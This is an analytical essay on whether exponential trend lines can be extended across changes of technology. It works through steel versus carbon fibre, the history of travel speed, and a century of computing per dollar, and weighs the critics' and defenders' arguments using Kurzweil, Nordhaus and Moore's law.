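# Extending exponential trends in computing across changes of technology

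## The question, the steel and carbon-fibre analogy, and the reply

Trend extrapolation is a forecasting method that fits a curve to past measurements of a technology and extends it into the future. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, a review of 25 studies that use the method, note that success depends on choosing a suitable curve. In computing and artificial intelligence, forecasters usually choose an exponential, and the measurements often come from successive technologies that did the same job, such as vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. A single trend fitted to such a mixed record is a pooled line. Forecasters have used pooled lines to predict the price of computing decades ahead and to put dates on human-level AI.

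Critics object that extending a trend across changes of technology is like fitting one line to the strength of steel and carbon fibre and using it to predict the strength of the next material, because each technology has its own limits and rate of improvement. Defenders reply that the historical record is the only basis for a forecast. Both sides have a point, and the extent to which each is right depends on some simple mathematics.

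### Exponential trends and doubling times

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. The doubling time, T, is how long it takes to double. A quantity that starts at y₀ reaches, after t years,

y = y₀ × 2^(t/T).

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log y = log y₀ + (log 2 / T) × t,

which is the equation of a straight line in t. On a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by the same number (1, 10, 100, 1,000), an exponential trend is therefore straight, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. A growth rate of g per year corresponds to a doubling time of ln 2 / ln(1 + g).

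The best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular interval. If the interval is two years, the growth rate is about 41% a year. Few other technologies come near that. IEEE Spectrum's *Moore's Curse* puts performance gains in energy, materials and transport mostly at 1.5 to 3% a year, at which rates performance doubles every 23 to 47 years. The fuel efficiency of new American cars rose by 2.5% a year from 1973 to 2014, and the energy needed to make a tonne of steel fell by about 1.7% a year from 1950 to 2010. Steady trends at these rates are also straight lines on a logarithmic scale, but much flatter ones.

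Anyone who extends such a line has to get the slope right, because errors in it compound. A quantity that doubles every two years grows about 33,000-fold in thirty years, while one that doubles every three years grows about 1,000-fold. The two lines may be hard to tell apart on a chart of the past few years.

### Strength per kilogram

The natural measure for comparing the steel and carbon fibre in the analogy is specific strength, which is tensile strength (the pull per unit of area at which a material breaks) divided by density. A rod of mild steel hung from one end would snap under its own weight at a length of about 5 kilometres, while the best fibre below would snap at about 400 kilometres.

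MIT OpenCourseWare lists the strength and density of three common steels. Monroe Engineering's *Guide to Tensile Strength* includes a far stronger maraging steel, which gets its strength from nickel and a long heat treatment. Toray's *T300 Technical Data Sheet* describes the company's baseline carbon fibre, and a second Toray sheet describes a much later one, T1100G.

| Material | Year | Strength (MPa) | Density (g/cm³) | Strength per kilogram (kN·m/kg) |
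|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild steel (1020) | 1860 | 380 | 7.8 | 49 |
| Stainless steel (304) | 1920 | 590 | 7.8 | 76 |
| High-strength steel (4340) | 1940 | 1,550 | 7.8 | 199 |
| Maraging steel (2800) | 1960 | 2,693 | 8.0 | 337 |
| Carbon fibre T300 | 1974 | 3,530 | 1.76 | 2,006 |
| Carbon fibre T1100G | 2014 | 7,000 | 1.79 | 3,911 |

The years for the steels are assumed round numbers, adequate for drawing a line but not reliable as historical dates. T1100G appeared in 2014, according to the Japan Chemical Fibers Association's *TORAY has developed carbon fiber with higher tenacity* (2014). T300 is listed forty years earlier in the table because Toray credits it with a "40-year production history".

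Suppose a forecaster in the 1960s fits an exponential trend to the strength per kilogram of the four steels. The trend doubles every 37 years, reaching about 350 in 1974 and about 740 in 2014. The carbon fibre T300 has nearly six times the 1974 value, and T1100G has more than five times the 2014 value. The forecaster could not have predicted the strength of either fibre from the data on steels.

Fitting one line to all six materials lowers the doubling time to 22 years, which implies a 3.5-fold gain every forty years. Carbon fibre improved slightly less than twofold in the forty years between T300 and T1100G, a doubling time of about 42 years. The pooled line is too steep because it treats the jump from steel to carbon fibre as part of the ordinary yearly improvement. From mild steel to T1100G, strength per kilogram doubled 6.3 times. Improvements in steel account for 2.8 of those doublings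 and improvements in carbon fibre for 1.0. The other 2.6, about two-fifths of the total, came from the switch from maraging steel to T300.

On these dates the steels' doubling time is 37 years and carbon fibre's is 42, so a forecaster who applied the steels' slope to the fibres would have done rather well, which is awkward for the critic. But the match is luck, because it depends on including mild steel. Without it, the doubling time for the other three steels is 19 years, and a forecaster would have needed the fibre data to know which set of steels to use.

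The size of the jump also depends on what one measures. In an aircraft wing, carbon fibre is set in resin, which adds weight but carries little load. MIT OpenCourseWare gives a carbon-fibre laminate a strength of 550 MPa at a density of 1.5, or 367 per kilogram, only 9% better than the maraging steel. At the prices in the same table ($110 a kilogram for the laminate, $0.50 for mild steel), a dollar buys roughly thirty times as much strength in mild steel. The same change of material is therefore a sixfold gain for bare fibre, a modest gain for finished laminate, and a large loss in strength per dollar. Computing forecasts usually concern work per dollar, and a new device can perform very well in the laboratory without changing that trend.

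### The two arguments

The critics' argument runs as follows.

1. Each technology has its own limit and its own rate of improvement.
2. The slope of a pooled line mixes improvement within technologies with jumps between them.
3. The past record does not fix when the next jump will come, or how large it will be.
4. Therefore the slope of a pooled line is a poor guide both to the present technology and to its successor.

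The defenders' argument is shorter.

1. Evidence about the future can come only from the past.
2. In the past, the quantity kept growing at a roughly steady rate through several changes of technology, although hardly anyone could have described the next technology in advance.
3. Therefore the best forecast is that it will go on growing at that rate, through technologies that nobody can describe yet.

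The critics' argument depends mostly on its third premise, which is too strong as stated. If new technologies had arrived at even intervals, each bringing a gain of similar size, the record would be decent evidence about the next arrival. The steel and carbon-fibre example cannot test this because it contains only one change of technology. A record that spans five technologies is better, but it still contains only four changes, even if the chart shows hundreds of machines.

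The defenders' argument conflates a weak claim, that every forecast rests on past data, with a strong one, that a forecaster should therefore fit one line to all of it. The weak claim is hard to deny if "past data" covers everything people have learned about the world, and not only earlier points on the same curve. In *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025), Ege Erdil, a researcher at the institute Epoch AI, describes two ways of forecasting AI. One extrapolates from past capabilities and how fast they have changed. The other reasons from first principles, using what the human brain can do and what resources it uses, how much training data exists in each field, and how much it costs to tell a system whether it has done a task well. People have measured all of these things, but none of them is a point on a trend line.

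The blogger Scott Alexander, a prominent defender of extrapolation, also treats it as a fallback. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published in Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, he writes that the best way to predict how long a trend will last is to understand the process behind it. An epidemiologist who knows how fast a disease spreads, how likely patients are to recover and how many people are susceptible can forecast the peak without extending any curve. Only someone who does not understand the process should rely on the trend's record, and Alexander recommends that they use Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something of unknown lifespan will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. He puts the burden of proof on people who expect AI progress to stop short of some alarming level, saying they should either offer a model of the process or explain why Lindy's law does not apply.

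That is a fair demand on people who predict a halt, but it does not help a forecaster choose a slope. Even the default needs a starting date, because a forecaster who counts from the beginning of the pooled record will expect the trend to continue for longer than one who counts from the last change of technology.

### A pooled line or a segmented fit

The alternative to a pooled line is a segmented fit, with separate trends for the data before and after a change of technology. In the materials example, one line would fit the steels and another the fibres. Both methods use past data, in this case the same six numbers, so the weak claim that every forecast rests on past data is equally compatible with both. To justify the pooled line, a defender must also assume that whatever produced the earlier changes of technology will keep producing them at the same pace.

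That premise may well be true of some technologies. Buyers want the job done more cheaply regardless of the device, and a company whose product is nearing a limit has a strong reason to pay for research into a replacement. If these steady incentives set the pace of progress, the particular device matters little, and the pooled line captures what persists from one device to the next. But if the pace depended on a few discoveries in physics, we have no such reason to expect the next one on time. A straight line on a chart does not establish the premise, because the premise is about what causes the trend.

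A forecaster also can't settle the choice by checking which method follows the past more closely. A single line is a special case of a segmented fit, so the segmented fit always matches the old data at least as well. It also has more freedom to follow noise. The useful comparison is on data that neither fit has used. Epoch AI ran this kind of test on four measures of AI capability in *Have AI capabilities accelerated*. Its researchers fitted several curves, including a single straight trend and one that allowed a separate trend for reasoning models (language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering). They then compared how well each curve predicted results that had not been used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which the researchers attribute to the reasoning models. In some cases, then, a change of technology does alter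 the slope, and the data can show it.

But the data can show it only after some time has passed, and this is the defenders' best practical argument. In 1974 a forecaster using a segmented fit had only one carbon fibre to work with, which was not enough to calculate a rate of improvement. Anyone who wanted a forecast that year had to take a rate from elsewhere, most obviously from the record of earlier materials. A segmented fit is weakest just after a change of technology, when people most want to know what comes next. The sensible response is to use the earlier rate with a wide margin of error and replace it as measurements of the new technology come in. The doubling in carbon fibre took decades and several grades of fibre. By the Japan Chemical Fibers Association's account, T1100G was only about 10% stronger than the fibre available before it.

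### Stacked S-curves

Critics and defenders can agree that no single technology improves exponentially for ever. Its growth usually follows an S-curve, or sigmoid, which starts out exponential and flattens as it nears a limit. The standard formula is the logistic curve,

y = E / (1 + E/K),

where K is the ceiling and E is the exponential that growth would have followed without one. A little algebra shows that y falls short of E by exactly the fraction y/K. A technology at 5% of its ceiling is 5% below the exponential; at 20% of its ceiling it is 20% below. If measurements scatter by 20% or so, as they easily do, the bend is hard to see until the technology is within two or three doublings of its limit. Early data reveal the growth rate well and the ceiling hardly at all.

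A succession of technologies, each with its own S-curve, can nevertheless add up to something close to an exponential. The best-known advocate of this view is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who counted five technologies in a century of computing in Edge's *One Half an Argument*. Suppose that each new technology raises the performance ceiling 100-fold and that a new one arrives every 15 years. A hundredfold gain is 6.6 doublings, so overall performance doubles about every 2.3 years. Over a long enough period, the combined curve looks like a straight line on a logarithmic scale, even though each technology's curve bends.

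Over short periods, the trend looks more like a staircase. Suppose each technology makes its hundredfold gain in ten years and then stalls for five. The doubling time is 1.5 years during the climb, and there is no growth during the stall. The pooled doubling time of 2.3 years is the average over the full fifteen-year cycle and doesn't match the growth rate in either phase. A forecaster who cares about the next three years should therefore look at where the present technology stands on its own curve. The pooled line is more useful for forecasting the next fifty years, if new technologies keep coming.

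The risk lies in that condition. If the next technology arrives 15 years late, the extended line is by then 100 times too high. Such a delay can happen by chance. Suppose that new technologies arrive at random, still once every 15 years on average. The chance that none arrives in a given 15 years is then 1/e, or about 37%. There is also a 26% chance that two or more arrive, in which case the line is too low. Over 60 years, the expected number of arrivals is four, but there is a 24% chance of two or fewer, which would leave the line at least 10,000 times too high. Under this assumption, a long wait also does not make the next technology any more likely to arrive soon.

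In an industry that plans successor technologies years ahead, their arrival is probably more predictable than chance, but they certainly don't arrive on a fixed schedule. To find out where a real technology falls between these extremes, we can look at records that span a change of technology and see what happened to the trend line.

The first question about any such record is what was measured. Carbon fibre beats steel on strength per kilogram but loses on strength per dollar, so a forecast depends on which measure its author picked. The second question is what changed. A better grade of steel, a new material and a larger budget can each raise the next point on a chart, but they have different limits, and only some of them can happen again. The third question, and the hardest to answer without hindsight, is whether the rate of improvement stayed about the same after the change, so that a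 line drawn beforehand and extended at the same slope would have passed near the later points.

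## Travel speed: a trend that passed through several engines and then stopped

Travel speed is a good first example because the measure is simple and people have raised the record with a long series of different machines. In a famous 1953 forecast, US Air Force officers extended a speed curve and correctly predicted when the first satellite would launch.

### The Air Force's curve

In The Technium's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly describes how the Air Force Office of Scientific Research plotted the speeds of the fastest aircraft to date. New military aircraft took so long to design and deliver that the generals wanted some idea of what they should be paying for. The Wright brothers flew at 6.8 km/h in 1903 and at 60 km/h two years later. The record passed 1,000 km/h in 1947 and reached 1,215 km/h in 1953. Extending the curve implied that a machine would reach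 orbital speed, about 28,000 km/h, within four years and escape the Earth's gravity soon afterwards. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957, according to NASA's *Vanguard*, a history of an early American satellite programme.

The evidence that anyone made this forecast in 1953 is rather weak. Kelly quotes it from Damien Broderick's book *The Spike*, and Broderick told a mailing list in 1996 that he was citing the predictions of G. Harry Stine, an American rocket engineer and science fiction writer. Stine (1961) says in *How to Think a Science Fiction Story* that officers who had the curve could predict orbital speed for late 1957. He was well placed to know, because he worked closely with a former chief of the office that drew the curve. But he was writing more than three years after Sputnik, and he cites no document from 1953. The chart in Kelly's essay has the file name "Martino72-43",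 which may refer to Joseph Martino, a major at the Air Force Office of Scientific Research who wrote a chapter on forecasting technology for a 1972 book. If the chart comes from that chapter, it is even later than Stine's account.

Stine adds that the officers drew the curve to convince people that space flight was coming and that the Air Force should get moving. People tend to remember such arguments for a programme when they turn out to be right.

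Kelly also understates what people knew in 1953. He writes that none of the technology for these journeys existed then, but Project RAND, a research group serving the Army Air Forces, had produced a *Preliminary Design of an Experimental World-Circling Spaceship* in May 1946. Two years later a Defense Department panel judged a satellite feasible but could find no use for one that justified the cost. The curve added a date, which depended on decisions that governments had not yet made. The White House announced its satellite plan only in July 1955, as a contribution to an international year of geophysical research.

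Still, a forecaster who trusted the curve would have predicted better than most of the experts. The editor who reprinted Stine's article collected several forecasts published in the years around Sputnik, including those of I. M. Levitt, director of the Fels Planetarium, and of *Look* magazine, which pooled scientific opinion.

| Forecast | First person in orbit | First person on the Moon |
|---|---|---|
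| Levitt, shortly after Sputnik | 1968 | about 2000 |
| *Look*, early 1958 | 1970–1980 | 1990s |
| Stine, around the time of Sputnik | 1967 | none given |
| *Look*, January 1960 | by end of 1961 | 1967–1969 |
| What happened | 1961 | 1969 |

Stine's guess was six years too late, although the Air Force had supposedly drawn its curve four years earlier. By 1960, the experts' pooled forecast was almost exactly right.

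### Steeper than an exponential

An ordinary exponential trend would not have predicted orbital speed in 1957. The aircraft record grew from 60 km/h in 1905 to 1,215 km/h in 1953, or about 6.5% a year, doubling every 11 years. Orbital speed was 23 times faster still, which is four and a half more doublings, so the trend would have reached it in about 2003. Starting from the Wrights' slow first flight in 1903 makes the trend steeper, but it still doesn't reach orbital speed until 1983.

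To predict space flight in 1957, the curve had to bend upwards even on a logarithmic scale, and Stine says it did. His curve started with a man walking at 4 miles an hour and continued through horses, ships, trains, aircraft and rockets. Each kind of vehicle improved quickly and then levelled off, and the next kind arrived after a shorter interval each time. He says science fiction writers had used a straight exponential and had generally predicted space flight for around 1975.

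A curve that keeps steepening in this way reaches infinity at a finite date. Stine put that date at 1982 and predicted that crewed vehicles would by then travel at "near-infinite speeds", though he admitted he had no idea how. He concluded from similar curves that by 1981 one person would control as much energy as the Sun produces, and that anyone born after 2000 would live for ever, barring accidents.

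Broderick, whose book helped to spread the story of the Air Force's success, dismissed Stine's trends in an extract he posted in 1997 as "idle curves linking four or five quite disparate historical trajectories". This is the critics' argument against pooled lines, and it applies equally to the forecasts of 1957 and 1982, because Stine read both off the same curve. The later record did not settle which curve to use either. In 1984 Murthy and Staib were still comparing eight models in *Forecasting maximum speed of aeroplanes*.

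### What limited each engine

Behind the curve was a series of engines, each of which got round an obstacle that had stopped the one before.

Propellers lose efficiency as an aircraft approaches the speed of sound, which is about 1,225 km/h at sea level and lower in the cold air higher up. The blade tips spin as well as travel forward, so they reach the speed of sound before the aircraft does. Shock waves then form on them, and extra engine power produces little extra thrust. By Stine's figures, aircraft speeds rose from about 320 km/h in the 1920s to 800 km/h in the late 1930s, close to the practical limit for propeller aircraft.

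A turbojet has no propeller. It compresses air with spinning blades, burns fuel in it, and drives the hot gas out of the back through a turbine that powers the compressor. Its limit is heat. Air warms up when an engine slows it at the intake, according to the formula

T_intake = T_air × (1 + 0.2 M²),

where the temperatures are in kelvin and M is the Mach number, the aircraft's speed as a multiple of the speed of sound. At high altitude, where the air is at about −56 °C, the intake temperature is about 118 °C at Mach 2 and 335 °C at Mach 3. The compressor then heats the air further. Since the turbine blades can stand only so much, a faster aircraft leaves less room to add heat by burning fuel.

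A ramjet has no compressor or turbine. Its forward speed compresses the incoming air, so it produces no thrust at a standstill. The Bomarc, an anti-aircraft missile described in Air & Space Forces Magazine (1958), took off on a rocket motor and switched to two ramjets once it was moving fast enough. By about Mach 5, the intake air is above 1,000 °C, and burning fuel in it adds less and less thrust.

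A rocket carries its own oxygen and can leave the atmosphere altogether, so neither drag nor intake heating holds it back for long. The difficulty is the weight of the propellant. The speed a rocket gains is

Δv = v_e × ln(m₀/m₁),

where v_e is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ the mass at launch and m₁ the mass once the propellant has gone. With an exhaust speed of 3 km/s, a single-stage rocket must weigh more than 13 times as much at launch as at burnout to reach an orbital speed of 7.8 km/s, even before any allowance for gravity and air resistance.

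The turbojet was better than the propeller for both airlines and air forces. The ramjet and the rocket were better only for customers who cared about speed and could accept using a booster or discarding most of the vehicle. From then on, the speed of the fastest machine and the speed of the fastest affordable journey diverged.

### Airliners since 1958

The energy scholar Vaclav Smil calculated the growth in passenger travel speed in IEEE Spectrum. A large ocean liner in 1900 made about 35 km/h, and the Boeing 707 of 1958 cruised at 885 km/h. That is a 25-fold increase in 58 years, or an average of 5.6% a year. The Boeing 787 cruises only a few percent faster than the 707. If speed had kept growing at the earlier rate for another 58 years, it would have reached about 22,000 km/h in 2016, fast enough to fly from London to New York in a quarter of an hour.

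Smil's figure comes from a line through two points, pooling a ship with an aircraft. Even the fastest liners of the 1950s travelled at less than 70 km/h, so most of the increase came from passengers' one-time switch from ships to aircraft.

This is also the highest rate in his comparison. American corn yields have risen by 2% a year since 1950, and the efficiency of indoor lighting rose by 2.6% a year from 1881 to 2014. Steam turbogenerators improved by 1.5% a year over the twentieth century, or 1.8% counting the switch to combined-cycle plants, which add a gas turbine. That change of technology barely altered the slope. Travel speed stopped rising after 58 years, so a forecaster in 1958 who took its fast growth as a sign of a robust trend would have been wrong.

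### The airspeed record

Military aircraft kept getting faster for longer. The Lockheed SR-71, an American reconnaissance aircraft, holds the speed record for a jet aircraft, set in July 1976 at about 3,530 km/h. If the record had kept growing at 6.5% a year, as it did from 1905 to 1953, it would have reached about 5,100 km/h by then and 118,000 km/h by 2026, nearly three times Earth's escape velocity.

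The SR-71 had turbojets, but at high speed they sent some of the air around the later compressor stages and straight to the afterburner, so they worked partly as ramjets do. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, is therefore only partly right to attribute the limit of about 3,500 km/h to ramjets. Engineers also already had faster engines. The X-15, a rocket aircraft released from a bomber in flight, reached about 7,270 km/h in 1967. It does not compete for the same record because it did not take off under its own power.

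Alexander's other explanation, that nobody had the economic or regulatory will to build something better, is stronger. The SR-71 was used to photograph other countries, and satellites could do much of that without a pilot. Rockets had therefore taken over part of the plane's work, but they were outside the category that the speed record covered.

### Why no faster airliner took over

Concorde carried paying passengers at about twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but only two airlines flew it, with fourteen aircraft between them. The rest of the industry stayed below the speed of sound, for reasons that were not all equally easy to foresee in 1958.

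The physics was already familiar. A supersonic aircraft makes shock waves for as long as it flies, and the energy in them comes from its fuel. The same shock waves reach the ground as a boom, which people living near air bases had heard for years. The heating could be predicted from the formula above.

Some of the weakness in demand was predictable too. Over the 5,600 km of an Atlantic crossing, replacing a 35 km/h ship with an 885 km/h jet saves more than six days. Doubling the jet's speed saves about three more hours, and all further increases together can save only another three. Every doubling looks the same on a logarithmic chart, but passengers pay to save time, and the 707 had already achieved nearly all the possible time savings.

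Other causes were much harder to foresee. Nobody in 1958 knew that the United States would ban civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, or that the price of oil would jump that same year. The British and French governments, which had plenty of economists, agreed in 1962 to build Concorde, which is evidence against Alexander's suggestion that a smart economist could have predicted that no country would pay for the next step. There were hints of a change in priorities. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Aerospace Forecast of Technical Requirements* (1960) predicted that designers would put more emphasis on reliability and simplicity over the next ten years, but this prediction was mainly about uncrewed military systems.

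Engineering effort continued after travel speeds stopped rising. *Speed is not the only measure of progress* quotes an exchange in which the novelist Charles Stross says that the aviation industry hit a "performance wall" around 1970, and that flying above Mach 0.9 is not commercially sustainable. The writer Alex Harrowell replies that civil aviation became economically and socially interesting only after that, and points to budget airlines. The years after 1970 might look like the best of all if progress were measured by how many people could afford to fly instead of by speed.

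The rocket therefore continued the Air Force's curve but not the line through the liner and the 707. A government that wanted a small object in orbit could accept the cost, but an airline could not, so passenger speeds fell short of the line even though a machine capable of 22,000 km/h had existed for almost the whole period. For a forecast of what people will use to come true, the next technology has to be affordable as well as possible, and nobody in 1958 could have known from past speeds alone whether it would be affordable.

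### Stross's comparison with computing

In *Shaping the future*, a talk he gave in Munich in 2007, Stross described maximum travel speed as an S-curve that rose most steeply between 1920 and 1950 and flattened after 1970. The fastest spacecraft of the day, New Horizons, was only about twice as fast as an Apollo craft of the late 1960s, whereas in the 1930s top speeds had doubled in less than a decade. (NASA's Parker Solar Probe has since gone far faster, by falling towards the Sun.) He said that around 1950 everyone expected faster transport and hardly anyone was thinking about computers. He thought computing in 2007 was where transport had been in the 1930s, with everyone expecting wild gains to continue, and that the number of components per chip would stop growing when the components neared the size of atoms.

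Frase (2011), in *The Perils of Extrapolation*, used the comparison with travel speed to argue against writers who were extending Moore's law far into the future. The comparison shows that a trend can continue through several changes of technology and still stop. It can't be used to date a slowdown, because early data reveal so little about a ceiling.

There is also a physical reason to expect the computing trend to last longer. Kelly observes that the technologies with sustained exponential growth all work by making things smaller. Moving large objects faster, he notes, takes energy, which does not get cheaper nearly as fast. The energy of a moving aircraft rises with the square of its speed, while a smaller transistor can use less energy each time it switches. He repeats Gordon Moore's joke that an airliner that had improved like a chip would be the size of a shoebox, though it would cost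 $500 and circle the Earth in twenty minutes on five gallons of fuel.

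## A century of computing per dollar, from mechanical calculators to AI chips

The best-known example in technology forecasting of a single trend line drawn across several technologies is Ray Kurzweil's chart of computing per dollar. It plots, on a logarithmic scale, how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation, from about 1900 onwards. Each point is a particular machine, such as one that helped count the US census or one that helped break the German Enigma cipher. The machines belong to five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays (switches that an electromagnet opens and closes), vacuum tubes, separate transistors, and integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one chip. Across all five, the computing that $1,000 buys has doubled about every two years.

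Kurzweil attributes the steady growth to stacked S-curves, and says the pressure to find a successor grows as each technology's limit becomes apparent. Engineers could shrink vacuum tubes only until they no longer held a vacuum, and transistors then replaced them. In a reply to a critic, written around 2001 and published by Edge, he expected flat integrated circuits to reach their limits in ten to fifteen years. Dozens of projects were already working on three-dimensional circuits, which he thought would be the sixth technology.

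He also answered the comparison with transport, arguing that communication technologies had met many of the needs that people once met by travelling, so there was little pressure to invent a faster vehicle. The dates don't fit this argument very well. Airliners stopped getting faster after 1958, decades before anyone could hold a useful meeting by video, and the number of people flying kept growing.

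Kurzweil's stronger claim, which he calls the law of accelerating returns, is that the growth rate itself rises. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he says that the rate of progress doubles every decade and that the twenty-first century will bring almost a thousand times as much technical change as the twentieth. The factor of a thousand comes from ten doublings (2¹⁰ = 1,024), but no measurement could confirm it, because there is no unit for technical change in general. Computing per dollar can be measured, and a rising growth rate would shorten its doubling time. On Kurzweil's chart the doubling time has shortened, averaging two years over the whole record but about one year in recent decades. The points curve upwards even on a logarithmic scale, as the Air Force's points did for speed.

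### The choice of points

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, asked whether Kurzweil was "stacking the deck by choosing points that fit the curves he wants to find". Kurzweil replied that the trends become clearer as he adds more points. He asked whether Lanier really imagined that some calculating device from 1901 had better price-performance than the devices of 2001, or that a 1995 machine could compete with a 2001 one.

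Presumably not, but that answer supports only the end points. A straight line, a steady upward bend, and forty flat years followed by a steep climb could all join the same two machines, and each would lead to a different forecast. Telling them apart requires the points in between, which depend a good deal on the choice of machine. The economist William Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, calculated that a supercomputer with a 2002 list price of $50 million cost about 34 times as much per unit of performance as a Dell personal computer of 2004. That difference is about five doublings, or ten years' progress on Kurzweil's line, between machines two years apart.

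The measured rate of improvement also depends on the choice of benchmark, a standard set of tasks for timing computers. Nordhaus compared two benchmarks on the same 30 personal computers over eleven months. Performance per dollar improved at a rate of 38% a year on one and 24% on the other. He asked the publishers why the rates differed and got no explanation.

Kurzweil's rule was to plot the best price-performance of the day, which is reasonable because it tracks what a well-informed buyer could get. But it also makes the early part of the chart depend on very few machines, and at least one of them is suspect. The chart has an "Analytical Engine" at about 1898. If this is the machine Charles Babbage designed in the 1830s, it had neither a measured speed nor a selling price, because nobody built it in his lifetime.

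Lanier also complained that only the brute quantities were growing. He said computers responded to a keypress more slowly than they had fifteen years before. Kurzweil invited him to try doing real work on a fifteen-year-old computer, and blamed the delays on users who keep asking for more functions. Both could be right. The chart counts calculations, and if each new version of a program needs more of them to do the same job, the user gains less than the chart suggests.

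### The shifting definitions of Moore's law

In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), the Finnish researcher Ilkka Tuomi disputed the evidence for Moore's law, the part of the record that most people trust. He argued that the law had never accurately described how chips improved.

His first point is that the law has had several meanings. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on the chip with the lowest cost per component had doubled every year. In 1975 he counted the components on the most complex chips instead, and predicted a doubling every two years. In the 1980s people began to say that the number of transistors doubled every 18 months. In the 1990s they applied the same doubling time to the power of microprocessors, and then to computing power at a fixed cost. These doubling times produce very different growth over ten years,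 about 1,000-fold at 12 months, 100-fold at 18 months and 32-fold at 24 months.

Tuomi also went through Moore's evidence. Moore had predicted in 1965 that a chip would hold 65,000 components by 1975. In 1975 he calculated that chips had become 20 times larger since 1959 and that finer dimensions had packed components 32 times more densely, together giving a 640-fold increase. He attributed the remaining factor of 100 to "circuit and device cleverness". But the chip he had in mind was a 16,384-bit memory device, which he plotted at about 32,000 components and then counted as 64,000 in his calculation. Intel sold it for only a few months and did not introduce a 64-kilobit memory chip until 1979.

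This delay counts against the law, but its effect on the trend is modest. If chips took until 1979 to reach 65,000 components, the number of components doubled about every 15 months from 1959 instead of every 12, which is still exponential growth. But a forecaster who used the 12-month doubling time for the next thirty years would have ended up 64 times too high.

Kurzweil's general defence was that Moore's law is just one method of bringing exponential growth to computers. His chart does not count components, so it does not depend on Moore's figures. Nordhaus found that computing power grew 18% a year faster than Moore's law would imply between 1982 and 2001. Of Tuomi's criticisms, only his warning about method still applies. People who already believed in the trend chose the quantity, the chip and the doubling time after the fact, and the same could easily happen with a chart of computing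 per dollar.

### Nordhaus's independent record

Nordhaus assembled his own series from 253 computing devices, starting with pencil and paper in 1850. His unit of computing power is one person working by hand, who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80. He used addition times for the oldest machines, a formula combining speed, memory and the length of the numbers for computers from the Second World War to about 1975, and benchmarks for later ones. The cost of a machine includes its price, spread over its working life, and its estimated running costs.

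Errors could build up in a series that joins several measures end to end. To check, Nordhaus had a colleague run a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on an ordinary Dell computer. By this direct test, the computer was 470 billion times as powerful as a person working by hand. The joined series gave 410 billion, which is close for a series with so many links.

By 2006 a dollar bought about 7 trillion times as much computing as in 1850, but the growth was very uneven. Nordhaus reports logarithmic growth rates, so the doubling time is ln 2 (0.693) divided by the rate.

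| Period | Fall in the cost of computing (logarithmic rate per year) | Doubling time of computing per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | about 115 years |
| 1945–1955 | 45.1% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 42.5% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 36.3% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 21.6% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 74.3% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 60.8% | 1.1 years |

Nordhaus estimated the date of the break in the trend from the data. The best fit was 1944, although the neighbouring years fit almost as well.

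The typical machine of the early 2000s gave nearly 700 billion times as much computing per dollar as the typical machine of 1900–1939. A forecaster in 1935 who fitted a line to the earlier points would have predicted growth of 0.6% a year, which would give about one and a half times as much computing per dollar in 2006 as in 1935. Growth at the top of the margin of error, about 2.6% a year, would give six times as much.

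Even a careful forecaster in the first half of the twentieth century could have underestimated how much computing would improve. In 1909 the Burroughs company, promoting its adding machines, claimed only that they let a clerk add a column of figures six times as fast. As late as 1946, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's most expert electric calculator operator in four of five contests in Tokyo. The champion took an average of 75 seconds to add 50 numbers, and the calculator operator took 120.

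Nordhaus acknowledges that the early data are poor. He found figures for 32 technologies from before 1940 and considers only 12 of them reasonably reliable, and estimates for the same machine can differ by a factor of three. If the estimates for 1900 and 1935 were both wrong by that much, in opposite directions, the true growth rate could have been about 7% a year, a doubling every ten years. That is still only a third of the rate in the worst decade after the war, so the break is almost certainly real.

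The biggest change in Nordhaus's series came during the Second World War, when engineers developed relay and vacuum-tube computers and the idea of a stored program. Early uses included calculating the paths of shells and designing atomic weapons. This history fits poorly with the popular claim that wars and depressions did not affect the long-run trend.

After the war, the pooled line fits much better. Transistors replaced vacuum tubes in computers between 1956 and 1961, and the rate of improvement hardly changed. Critics who hold that each technology has its own rate would have to call this a coincidence. The largest later change in the rate came around 1985, without a new device. Fitting a separate segment to each technology would have missed this change, because computers had used microprocessors since 1971. Nordhaus notes that the gains of the last three decades came from improving one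 basic technology whose design stayed largely the same.

A forecaster in 1980 who extended the post-war trend would have been right that exponential growth would continue, but would still have badly underestimated its rate. The cost of computing had fallen by 37% a year since 1945, and after 1980 it fell by 64% a year. By 2006, a dollar bought over 1,000 times as much computing as the forecaster would have predicted. At the earlier rate, computing per dollar would not have reached its 2006 level until about 2025.

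Nordhaus's figures only partly support Kurzweil's claim that the growth rate itself rises. Growth was enormously faster after 1945 than before, and it sped up again after 1985. But the growth rate fell in each of the three decades after 1955, and Nordhaus could not explain why. A pattern of two sudden jumps with a long decline between them does not look like a law, and it cannot be used to predict when the next jump would come.

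### Why companies jump to a new technology

The defenders' argument depends on successor technologies continuing to arrive. In *Exponential Laws of Computing Growth*, the computer scientists Denning and Lewis (2017) give a more concrete reason to expect this than Kurzweil's general pressure. They say that companies sustain exponential growth by "technology jumping", or switching to a new technology when the current one reaches the point of diminishing returns.

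When a year of engineering improves the old technology by only a few percent, the same effort can improve a newer one more, even if the newer one still performs worse. A company that stays with the old technology then risks losing customers to a rival that switches.

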